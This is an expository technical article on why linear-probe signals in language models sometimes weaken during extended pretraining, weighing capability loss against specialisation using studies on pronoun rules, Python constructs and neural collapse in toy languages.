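# When a probe signal fades during long pretraining: capability loss or specialisation in language models

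## What a probe measures, and what it means for its signal to fall

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the internal activity of a neural network. A researcher runs a language model on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, records some of the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and trains the classifier to predict the label from those numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the numbers contained information about the label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time, since they add almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model. Other researchers use them to follow what a model learns during training.

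A probe's signal sometimes weakens during training, meaning that a property it could easily read earlier becomes harder to read. The model may have lost an ability, or it may do the same work in a reorganised way. The measurements at the two points in training may also not be comparable, or the probe may have picked up something the model never used. The probe's score alone is rarely enough to distinguish these explanations.

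### Pretraining, checkpoints and activations

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of a language model's training. The model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of that token's probability, usually measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a few projects, among them Pythia, OLMo and OpenCoder, publish theirs. Most research on how models change internally during training depends on these public checkpoints.

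Developers often change the data partway through training, so a checkpoint's date does not fully describe its training. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares the released base model of OLMo 3 with seven first-stage checkpoints, and notes that the released model also went through a mid-training stage and a long-context stage after the main run. A difference between a first-stage checkpoint and the released model can therefore come from more training, different training, or both.

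Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, while its weights stay the same for every input. OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 24 layers and a residual stream 2,240 numbers wide. Each layer also contains 6,144 neurons, whose outputs feed back into the stream. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) trained probes on both the residual stream and the neurons of this model and got somewhat different readings from the two.

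### The linear probe and its readings

The commonest probe is linear. Write h for the activation vector at one layer and one token position. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a single offset b. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function σ maps the resulting score z to a value between 0 and 1, so that p serves as the probability that the example has the property. A score of zero gives p = 0.5, and the activations with that score form a flat boundary through the space of possible activations. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to predict the labelled examples as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights, while the language model stays fixed. Wu and Wei's single-layer probe has 3,584 weights on the 7-billion-parameter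 version of Qwen2.5. A classifier this small can do little computation of its own, so it succeeds when the model has already encoded the information along some direction.

Researchers must choose which tokens and layers to probe. Wu and Wei probe the last token of the prompt at several depths; across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the best layer was between 64 and 80 per cent of the way up. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of moral and linguistic distinctions, instead averages the activations over the whole sequence and fits a separate probe at every layer. If the best layer changes during training, a probe tied to one layer can lose signal even though the information has only moved to another layer.

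A fitted probe yields several measures, which can lead to different conclusions. Accuracy is the share of new examples that the probe classifies correctly. It needs to be compared with chance, which is 1/2 for two equally common classes and 1/9 for nine. Even chance can be too low a baseline. When Wilam probed a version of OpenCoder with random weights, the median accuracy on the residual stream was already 0.653, because activations carry traces of the input even without training. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, guard against a related problem, in which a probe memorises its training words. They train an identical probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's to get a measure they call selectivity.

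AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the decision boundary lies. Some authors report 1 − AUROC and call it the probe error.

The margin is the score z, counted as positive when the example falls on the correct side and negative otherwise. Some authors divide it by the length of w to get a geometric distance. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, the same quantity that pretraining minimises for tokens.

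The choice of measure affects whether a probe's signal appears to fall. Suppose a positive example has a score of 4 at one checkpoint and 1 at a later one. The probe classifies it correctly both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the probability it gives to the correct label drops from 0.98 to 0.73 and its log loss rises from 0.02 to 0.31. If the same happened to every example, accuracy would be perfect at both checkpoints, but the margin would shrink by three quarters. Once accuracy reaches its ceiling, or saturates, only the other measures show further change.

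### Frozen probes, refitted probes and tests that are not probes

To follow a property over training, a researcher can fit w at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to all the others (a frozen probe), or fit a new w at each checkpoint (a refitted probe). If training rotates the direction that separates true from false statements, a frozen probe loses accuracy even though the statements remain as separable as before, while a refitted probe finds the new direction and keeps its accuracy. However, a refitted probe can have the same accuracy at two checkpoints that represent the property quite differently. Wilam refits the probe at each checkpoint, as do Wu and Wei, so the results below concern how readable a property is at each checkpoint and don't show that one fixed direction survives.

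In this literature, "probe" can also mean a test of the model's output that involves no classifier. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, call the prefix "Sue cried because" a conflict probe item and score it by whether the model prefers "she" or "he" as the next word. The same paper also uses "probe" for reading the gender of the cue from internal activations. From here on, "behavioural test" means a measurement of output, and "probe" means a classifier on activations.

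### Training far past the compute-optimal point

Worries about fading signals attach mostly to long training runs, and there is a standard yardstick for "long". Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. With C fixed, a developer can afford a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The compute-optimal choice is the pair that gives the lowest loss for that budget. In the usual formula the loss is

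L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

with constants fitted to many training runs. Putting D = C / (6N) into the formula and minimising over N gives an optimal ratio of tokens to parameters that grows as C^((α − β)/(α + β)). In practice α and β come out nearly equal, so the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes with the budget, a point that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out in full. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. The model that established it in 2022, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

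Extended pretraining means going far beyond that ratio. It is now common because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model at every query, so a small model trained for longer can be cheaper over its lifetime. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Gemma-7B on about 860, or 14 and 43 times the rule of thumb, according to token counts in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that Qwen2-0.5B was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the compute-optimal amount. OpenCoder-1.5B was trained on two trillion tokens, nearly 70 times its compute-optimal amount.

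The compute-optimal point, about 20 tokens per parameter, is the split between model size and training data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. The loss normally keeps falling well past this point if training continues, so there is no reason to expect a probe signal to start falling there.

### Losing an ability, changing the method, narrowing

Capability loss is a fall in what the model can do on held-out tasks that need the ability. Held-out items are those not used to train the probe or choose the checkpoints. In one form of capability loss, called displacement, a competing habit overrides a rule the model had learned, while the model still handles the surrounding construction. In Li and Sreedhar's pronoun example, a preference for "he" overrode the cue from a girl's name.

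Specialisation is a change in how the model represents or computes something, without any loss of performance on the ability. Narrowing is when the model gets better on the kind of text it trains on and worse elsewhere as a result. Some papers call this specialisation too, which is confusing because narrowing includes a real loss. For example, a code model that gets better at Python but worse at English grammar has narrowed, while one that starts using different neurons for the same Python, with no worse results, has specialised.

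A probe reading alone cannot distinguish capability loss from specialisation, so it needs to be paired with a behavioural test of the same ability at the same checkpoints. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* pairs a probe with a behavioural measure in a different setting. It inserts a signal for one of nine sentences into the model's activations, trains a probe to identify the sentence from the last token, and separately records which of nine answers the model ranks highest at that token. Two such measurements have four possible outcomes.

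| Probe signal | Held-out behaviour | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Capability loss, or narrowing if performance on the trained distribution has risen. The two falls may still have separate causes. |
| Falls | Holds | Specialisation, or a measurement that no longer compares like with like. Loss is unlikely within the range of the test. |
| Holds | Falls | The information remains readable, but the model no longer acts on it. Displacement is one possibility. |
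| Holds | Holds | No sign of a change in the ability, although the neurons behind it may still be changing. |

The bottom half of the table depends on the difference between information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses. Capability loss and specialisation can both be true of the same model, although the top half seems to present them as alternatives. A model can reorganise one ability while it loses another. Reorganisation can also cause a loss if a more compact representation serves common cases well but drops a detail that only rare cases needed.

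The row a result belongs in then depends on the test items. Suppose 95 of every 100 items are common cases and five are rare. If accuracy rises by two percentage points on the common cases and falls by thirty on the rare ones, overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points. Someone who looks only at the average will conclude that behaviour has not declined and that the model has specialised, and will miss the loss on rare cases.

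### Signals usually strengthen

Long training should not be expected to cause attenuation, a fall in the probe signal from an earlier checkpoint to a later one. The clearest evidence comes from Wu and Wei, at the University of Washington and Anthropic, who probed twelve intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-3 for the truth of short factual statements. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version names the Marine Corps, which is the correct answer for somebody else. The statements cover 37 kinds of fact, and the test set uses kinds that the probe was not trained on, so memorising answers would not help it much.

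With a million labels at each checkpoint, the probe error (1 − AUROC, where chance is 0.5) on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the released base model. The only increase came at the very end of the smaller model's training, when the error rose from 0.105 to 0.111 in the released version, after falling by 0.046 during the second stage.

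The procedure refits the probe and picks the best of several depths each time, so the curve shows that truth became easier to read somewhere in the model, not that the model's writing became more truthful. The varying layer probably doesn't explain the upward trend, because *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) keeps its probe at the middle layer, on a different task, and accuracy still rises over pretraining at several sizes of Pythia. Neither result rules out attenuation for some other property, but together they mean that attenuation needs an explanation where it is found and should not be assumed just because a model was trained for a long time.

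### Two cases where a signal weakens

Wilam, at University College London, found a mild case in OpenCoder-1.5B, using probes for 164 Python constructs such as the `for` loop. For each construct, one set of prompts used it as code and another contained the same token in a different role, for instance the word "for" inside a comment or a string. Wilam trained a probe for each construct on the residual stream at four points: random weights, 4.19 billion tokens, 84 billion tokens and the end of pretraining at about two trillion.

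| Point in training | Median accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Accuracy did not change after the first trained checkpoint. The median margin rose by a fifth and then fell by about a tenth, ending 7 per cent above its value at 4.19 billion tokens. The margin fell between the last two points for 149 of the 164 constructs, so a few odd constructs do not explain the decline. At 84 billion tokens the model had already trained on nearly three times the compute-optimal amount, so the whole measured decline happened during extended pretraining. With only four points, the peak could lie anywhere between the second and the last.

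Wilam does not interpret the falling margin as a lost ability. He mainly uses the result to argue against probes as a tracking tool. Once training has begun, the probes separate everything, so their accuracy no longer changes. The margin does change, but it is a single number and doesn't identify which neurons are involved. He also notes that the margin starts to fall at about the point where the model's raw response to the constructs starts to shrink. Because a margin depends on the scale of the activations as well as on how well the classes separate, the drop may not mean that the classes separate less well.

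Behavioural evidence from the same training run suggests that the capability was not lost. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured next-token loss at places where Python's grammar fixes or strongly constrains the next token, such as the colon that must follow `for x in y`. Of the 24 loss series, 20 stayed flat from 84 billion tokens to the end, four got worse and none improved. Over the full record, the size of the response fell for 148 of 169 constructs, and the set of neurons carrying each construct kept changing. This looks like the second row of the table, a weaker signal with steady behaviour.

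The match is looser than it looks. The behavioural series cover only 16 constructs, come from the same collection of generated prompts as the probe's examples, and test obligatory grammar, which is about the easiest thing a code model does. They could have missed a subtle decline in harder uses of the same constructs. Under Wilam's strictest threshold, 14 of the 24 series counted as getting worse.

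Probe accuracy can also decline. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for a word's identity, where "walked" counts as a form of "walk", and for its inflection, such as past tense. The probes predicted inflection with high accuracy from the earliest checkpoints onward. They predicted word identity best early on, and their accuracy tended to decline with further training. Pythia-6.9B was trained on only about 43 tokens per parameter, roughly twice the compute-optimal ratio, so this kind of decline does not require an extreme amount of training.

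Selectivity for word identity rose slowly over the same period. Selectivity is real accuracy minus accuracy on random labels, so it can rise while real accuracy falls only if random-label accuracy falls faster. Part of what the probes lost was therefore the ability to memorise arbitrary facts about individual word forms. Li and Subramani suggest that the models keep grammatical features, which constrain the form of the output, but encode less of the token's identity as their representations take in more context. They also acknowledge that part of the difference between word identity and inflection may come from the difficulty of the classification task, since there are far more words than inflections and many of the words are rare.

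## The case that a falling probe signal means a lost ability

The strongest reason to read a fading probe signal as capability loss is that a transformer computes its next-token probabilities only from the final layer's activation vector at the last position. If a task depends on some property of the text, such as the gender of a name, that vector must vary with the property. When it stops varying, the model can no longer do the task, whatever its weights still store.

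In the pronoun test from the previous section, a model should continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and "Tom cried because" with "he". Suppose the final vector contains no information about the name's gender. The model will then pick "she" at the same rate, q, after girls' names and boys' names. It scores q on the girls' names and 1 − q on the boys' names, so the two scores add up to 1. For example, a model that always picks "he" scores 0 on the girls' names and 1 on the boys' names. A sum above 1 shows that the name's gender affected the output.

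The argument holds when the information is absent, but a weak probe signal shows only that the probe did not detect it. A linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. Inferring a loss from a weak signal therefore requires cases where researchers measured both the signal and the ability and found that they fell together.

### A pronoun rule learned and lost in one run

*Natural Ungrokking*, from June 2026, is the most detailed record of an ability disappearing during ordinary pretraining. Li and Sreedhar trained a four-layer transformer with 11.5 million parameters for 4,400 steps of 65,536 tokens each. Some runs used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name, and others used filtered web text. Their pronoun test counts an item as correct if the model gives the right pronoun the higher probability. In conflict items such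 as "Sue cried because", the right pronoun is "she", but "he" is more common overall. In agree items such as "Tom cried because", "he" is both the right pronoun and the more common one.

In the web run that they describe most fully, the model scored 0.94 on conflict items by step 925 but close to zero between steps 3,500 and 4,400, while still scoring 1.00 on agree items. The mix of training text stayed the same, and it still contained evidence for the rule. Across three data budgets with three random seeds each, the model kept the rule in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs. One web run ended at 0.77, just below the threshold of 0.8.

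The collapse began at about step 2,800, after about 16 training tokens per parameter. Excessive training cannot explain it, because the compute-optimal ratio is about 20, and neither can the final learning-rate decay, which only started at step 3,080. The change was not visible in the training loss. *Linger and Lose* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models whose weights can take only a few values. These models lost stored facts late in training, while the training loss rose by only 0.14 to 0.19 nats. In their case the timing did follow the training schedule, since the collapse came at the same fraction of the run whether the model had 1,000 or 4,000 exposures to the data.

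Li and Sreedhar's main test has only twelve held-out pronoun items, each worth about eight percentage points. The three web runs with the full data budget ended with zero, two and two correct. A second set of 864 items, with different sentence frames, also showed the rise and fall, which makes an accident of wording unlikely. However, Li and Sreedhar's classification of the runs is more cautious than their summary. They label six of the nine web runs "unstable" because their accuracy was still changing near the end, two as never having learned the rule, and only one as "displaced".

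### Erasure or displacement

Li and Sreedhar distinguish displacement, in which a more frequent pattern overrides the rule, from erasure, in which the model loses the whole construction. Erasure should lower scores on both kinds of item, but the agree score was perfect, so they conclude that a general preference for "he" had displaced the gender rule.

The agree score of 1.00 excludes a general breakdown, but not the complete loss of the gender rule. A model that had forgotten everything about names and always ranked "he" above "she" would get the same score. Displacement is still a loss for someone who needs the right pronoun. The distinction between displacement and other kinds of loss matters more for whether the ability could be brought back, which needs separate tests.

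The conflict score's earlier rise may not show that the model had learned to use the names. On web text, the agree score was still climbing while the conflict score collapsed, so the agree score had been lower before. A model that favoured "she" after every name for a while, and then "he", would produce this pattern without using the names at all. The study's validity check would not catch this, because it requires only a high agree score at the end and no large drop from the maximum. A later experiment did produce such a bias, in a run that scored 0.92 on conflict items but failed the agree control because it favoured "she" indiscriminately.

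Public models provide clearer evidence. Li and Sreedhar gave the same test to checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-1B. In the smaller Pythia models, conflict accuracy rose and then collapsed, while agree accuracy stayed at or near its ceiling. At the peak, the two scores added up to far more than 1, so those models must have used the name's gender and later stopped using it.

### Whether the internal signal fell with the rule

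Alongside accuracy, Li and Sreedhar tracked what they call the contrast margin:

CM = (1/|P|) Σ [log p(she | x) − log p(he | x)]

The sum runs over a set P of prompts x that contain a girl's name. A positive margin means that "she" is the more likely continuation on average, and a negative margin means that "he" is. At the end of training, the margin averaged +3.68 nats in the TinyStories runs with the full data budget and −0.52 nats in the corresponding web runs. In two of the three web runs, the margin crossed zero within one checkpoint interval (100 steps) of when accuracy began to collapse. Both happened at step 2,800 in one run, while in the other the margin crossed zero at step 2,900 and accuracy began to collapse at step 3,000. The third run did not count because its margin had never reached the required 0.5 nats.

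This agreement in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The margin is an average computed from output probabilities, not activations, and an item counts as correct exactly when its own term in the sum is positive. An average tends to change sign at about the time most of its terms do. According to an appendix, both measures also use the same held-out prefixes. The margin shows how far the preference moved, but it is not an independent internal signal.

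Another analysis looked inside the model. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the margin between the scores for "she" and "he" splits exactly into a direct contribution from the last token's embedding and a contribution from the attention and MLP layers. The direct contribution stayed near zero in all three web runs. The layers' contribution rose as the rule emerged but ended negative, at −1.6, −0.4 and −1.5. The change was therefore in how the model processed the context. In the TinyStories runs, a single attention head in the last layer accounted for most of the attention heads' contribution, and removing it eliminated nearly all of the margin in most cases. No head had a comparable role in the collapsed runs.

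Only one measurement in the study is a probe in the sense used here. It averages the last-position activations separately for girls' names and boys' names in one sentence frame, then assigns each activation from a different frame to the nearer average. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Stage of training | TinyStories | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule emerged on web text | – | peak of 0.74, at step 175 |
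| While the rule worked | about 0.94 from step 500 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| End of training | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The comparison between corpora supports inferring a lost ability from a weak signal, because the signal was strong where the rule survived and near chance where it failed. The history of the web runs does not support this inference. Most of the fall in the signal came before the rule emerged, and the probe did little better than chance when conflict accuracy was highest. Either the probe missed information the model was using, or the model was using the names less than its conflict score implied. Someone monitoring this probe would have reported a lost ability just before the model acquired it. Li and Sreedhar treat the probe as a lower bound and rely only on the contrast between the corpora.

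Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found a closer match using a probe refitted at each checkpoint. They studied the MultiBERTs, retrained copies of BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They trained the probe to separate nouns from adjectives in ordinary text, then applied it to sentences of the form "The [noun] is [adjective]" with random vectors in place of both words, so only a word's position could reveal its class. Accuracy on these sentences spiked early in training and fell to chance by the end. When they put real words in swapped positions, as in "The happy is dog", the probe's answers came to follow each word's usual class rather than its position.

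The models had evidently memorised the class of common words and come to rely less on context. In a small synthetic task, where Anand and colleagues could score the output directly, accuracy on unfamiliar words also peaked early and then fell. The probe and output results come from different models, so they are not a paired measurement, but the match suggests a real loss that a test on familiar words would have missed. In 2023, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* had already shown transformers first solving a synthetic task from the context and then switching to memorised answers, while the training loss kept falling.

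The broadest data pairing probe scores with benchmark results come from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine new Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and refitted probes for seven linguistic properties during training. Each probe used a learned mixture of all layers, so it could still detect information that had moved to another layer. For most properties, probe scores levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but in the smaller models they later declined. Average benchmark accuracy also dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million. Probe scores and performance therefore declined in the same models, but the benchmarks test things like science questions and everyday physical reasoning, so they cannot link a particular probe's decline to a loss of the ability that relies on the property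 it measures.

### Destroying a rule and failing to restore it

If a competing pattern displaces a rule, changing how often the training text supports each one should change whether the rule survives. Li and Sreedhar tested this by editing TinyStories and training new models on the edited text. For the choice between "a" and "an", the original text used "an" before a vowel 23.4 times as often as "a". They changed some of these "an"s to "a" and left all other text unchanged.

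| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Supporting cases per contrary case | Mean final accuracy on conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.667 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell with every increase in the dose, while scores on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within 0.05 of their original level. A similar edit to the pronoun rule lowered the contrast margin from +3.68 to −2.99 at the full dose. The training text therefore controls whether the model has the rule at the end. With two thirds of the "an"s changed, the model learned the rule and then lost it, but with all of them changed it never learned the rule, so that row of the table is not a case of forgetting.

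The opposite edit failed. Li and Sreedhar added sentences to the web corpus that paired girls' names with "she" and boys' names with "he", in four doses, the largest with three times the density of support in TinyStories. Even at a third of that dose, "she" followed the added girls' names 3,565 times as often as "he" did, compared with 7.9 times for the test names in TinyStories. No run both recovered the rule and passed the agree control. When they put all the extra sentences before the usual point of collapse, one run reached 1.00 on conflict items while the sentences lasted, then lost the rule once the sentences ended.

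A lost rule may still be recoverable despite these results. The added names never appeared in the test, so the model had to generalise to other names, and it may have learned only about the names it was given. The runs also started from scratch on an altered corpus, so they do not show what brief fine-tuning would do to a model that had already lost the rule.

Li and Sreedhar registered their predictions before reading the relevant data. Of the 42 predictions, 22 succeeded, 12 failed and 8 had no valid score. All the scored predictions about destroying the pronoun rule succeeded, but half of those about restoring it in the main experiment failed. They also expected the "a/an" rule to survive when supporting and contrary cases were nearly equal, but none of the three runs reached the threshold.

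The study's attempt to rank rules by corpus support failed too, partly because the counting program recorded no events for girls' names in the web text. A simpler count gave 4,547 supporting cases and 9,908 contrary ones. The edits within TinyStories make it credible that poorly supported rules lose out, but the study has no working formula for how much support a rule needs.

### Declines in other tests of the output

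Two further studies from 2026 rely on behavioural tests, which they call probes, so they provide evidence about whether abilities fade but not about whether a classifier would detect the fading.

In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, a workshop study at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and Sreedhar tracked another model with 11.5 million parameters as it trained on a corpus like TinyStories. On most tests of word associations, the model met their criterion for reproducible learning across five seeds. Scores on three of the eight tests of sentence structure instead peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every seed. Accuracy fell from 74 to 24 per cent on ending a sentence, from 87 to 66 on continuing after a modal verb, and from 89 to 64 on the order of adjectives. So even on a corpus where the pronoun rule survives,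 a model can lose other rules.

Swapping activations between the peak and final checkpoints traced the end-of-sentence collapse to the first three layers. The effect was 38 percentage points in one run and 23 in another, where the evidence was weak (z = 1.83). In each run one attention head mattered most, but it was a different head each time. Some heads had opposite effects on different tests, which suggests that training had repurposed them rather than simply damaged them. If so, specialisation caused the loss. The study covers one small scale, and its abstract presents the mechanism as a hypothesis.

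*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) examined a much larger model for Spanish-language cybersecurity work, with 1.1 billion parameters. The model is meant to make tool calls, which are structured commands that another program can run. Each call opens with a special marker, and Santillana measured the probability that the model's answer would start with it. During a training phase on mostly prose, the average probability was 0.432 at step 36,000, and the model produced a valid call for three of five prompts. By step 38,000 the probability was 0.003 and the valid calls had stopped. By step 48,000 it was 0.00000059.

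Nearly all of the practical loss occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The test always takes the most probable token, so once another token is far ahead, a further fall in the marker's probability does not change the output. The lost ability was also modest. All three valid calls at step 36,000 were exact copies of training examples, so there is no sign that the model had ever learned to make calls in general. Unlike the pronoun runs, this run had also moved to a different mix of text.

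In a later phase devoted to tool use, the model's ordinary task score sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the marker's probability. The score peaked at 0.085 at step 14,000, when the probability was at its lowest for that phase. By step 16,000, the probability had risen more than fourfold and the score had dropped to 0.010. The model made no valid tool calls at either step. An answer could earn credit just by mentioning the tool's name, and the scores came from single runs with random sampling. A steady or rising task score is therefore poor evidence against a loss unless the test checks for the ability itself.

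### Losses in larger models

Model size is the main limit on applying *Natural Ungrokking* to current models. In Li and Sreedhar's test of public checkpoints, the pronoun rule emerged early in every model, from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B. The later collapse tended to be deeper in smaller Pythia models, and the 410-million-parameter model showed no collapse. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smaller ones also saw more text per parameter, roughly 4,300 tokens for the 70-million model and 730 for the 410-million one. Either model size or text per parameter could explain why the smaller models tended to collapse more. But the 410-million model kept the rule at more than 35 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, so long training does not by itself destroy the rule.

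Small Pythia models show other declines. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked induction, the copying of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, in Pythia-70M. The model's prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly an attention head attends to that earlier place, had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens. This is again an internal measure, and a lower score does not by itself show how much worse the model copied.

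Van der Wal and colleagues have a different explanation for why the declines stop at about 410 million parameters. They attribute the drop in benchmark accuracy to saturation, a late decline that affects small language models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) connects saturation with the softmax bottleneck. A model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a vector of fixed width by a matrix. If the width is smaller than the number of independent patterns in the true next-token probabilities, no choice of weights can predict correctly in every context. A small model may then give up accuracy in some contexts to gain it in others. On this account, the model lost the pronoun rule because it was too narrow, and a wider model would have kept it. This is compatible with displacement, since patterns would compete more in a narrower model.

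The collapse ends at 410 million parameters for one rule, but it may not end there for harder tasks. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that Pythia-410M reached 28 per cent on a difficult logical-deduction task at step 100,000 and later dropped to 4 per cent. Anand and colleagues also saw the ability to handle unfamiliar words fade in Pythia-1.4B. However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that OLMo-1B's general performance improved on every task tested as its pretraining continued to three trillion tokens, or around 3,000 per parameter.

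Some declines even grow with model size. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints on twelve multiple-choice tasks. The largest model, Pythia-12B, got worse during training on eight of the tasks. The evidence was clear for five tasks and suggestive for three, where only the largest one or two models declined. They called this inverse scaling over the course of pretraining. Pythia-12B had trained on only about 25 tokens per parameter, so extended pretraining did not cause these declines either.

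In Memo Trap, one of the five clear cases, the model must write a famous quotation with a changed last word. For example, it might have to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The more securely a model has learned the quotation, the more likely it is to write "fonder" instead. This resembles displacement, with a memorised phrase overriding the instruction, and it may explain why the relation to size is the reverse of the one for pronouns. A larger model would learn both the gender rule and the quotation more securely, but learning the quotation makes the Memo Trap error more likely.

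Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so declines on eight of the twelve are weak evidence of how common such losses are. They also had only one training run for each model size. They measured only the models' output, so their results don't show whether a probe would have detected any of the eight declines.

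## The case that the model has specialised

The training loss depends on a model's final activation vector only through the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't require that vector to stay easy for an outside classifier to read. Suppose a model first learns to recognise that the next word should be an animate noun, which narrows down the candidates. If it later learns to predict the right word more directly from the context, the probe signal for "animate" can fade from the final vector as a by-product of that improvement, without any prediction getting worse.

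If the model has specialised, it should do as well as before on held-out tasks that need the property. The property may also remain readable in earlier layers, where the model still uses it to work out an answer.

### Structure that fades in a toy language

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) produced this kind of fading under controlled conditions. A long passage almost never occurs twice in a corpus, so almost every long context comes with exactly one next token. The training target is then one-hot, meaning that it gives probability 1 to that token and 0 to all the others. One-hot targets don't show which contexts are alike, so the researchers asked how language models still learn that words fall into categories.

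Their simplest artificial language has 800 examples. Each consists of an ID number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768 dark_red small_circle", and the model must answer with a combined label, here "red_circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight labels. Each colour and shape comes in three variants, so the plain categories "red" and "circle" never appear in the input. Each ID occurs only once, so every context is unique. As a training target, red_circle is no more similar to red_square than to blue_star.

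Throughout training, Zhao and colleagues computed the inner product of the final-layer vectors for every pair of the 800 examples. They correlated the resulting similarity matrix with two ideal matrices. Each entry in the semantic matrix is the number of attributes that two examples share, and each entry in the label-only matrix shows only whether their labels match.

| Pair of examples | Semantic matrix | Label-only matrix |
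|---|---|---|
| Red circle and red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue square | 0 | 0 |

The label-only matrix represents neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 in classifiers trained until the training loss approached zero. All examples with the same label converge on a single vector, and the vectors for different labels spread out until every pair is equally far apart. In a collapsed image classifier, for example, cars are as far from trucks as they are from dogs. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF. With three labels it is an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron. With K labels, the vectors have equal length and the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), which is −1/7 for eight labels.

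The correlation with the semantic matrix rose early in training, approaching 1 in some models, and then declined. The correlation with the label-only matrix rose throughout. In the largest model, which had eight layers and vectors of 64 numbers, examples that shared a colour or a shape had visibly similar representations after 30 passes through the data. By 10,000 passes this similarity had weakened, and how similar two representations were depended mainly on whether the examples had the same label. The largest models showed both the strongest early structure and the most complete collapse, so the early structure did not come from a shortage of space.

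The semantic correlation cannot fall to zero, because both ideal matrices give their highest value to pairs with the same label. With equal numbers of examples per label, a fully collapsed model would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels and found the same rise and fall.

They also found the fall, though less complete, in two more complicated languages, one with a fixed sentence template and one with nested phrases. In the nested language, traces of the semantic structure were still visible after 10,000 passes, and the narrowest models kept the most.

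### Why the structure comes first

A simplified model explains the order of events. It has one learned vector per token, adds up the vectors of the tokens in an example, scales the sum to length 1 and compares it with a fixed vector for each label. If it starts out giving all labels nearly equal probability, the first step of training changes the unscaled vector of an example with label k by approximately

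Δz_k ≈ αη (w_k + m Σ_j s_jk w_j).

Here w_j is the vector for label j, m is the number of examples per label, and s_jk is the number of attributes that labels j and k share, which is 2 when j = k. The learning rate is η, and α depends on the length of the starting vectors. The term w_k comes from the example's own ID, and the sum comes from the colour and shape tokens the example shares with others.

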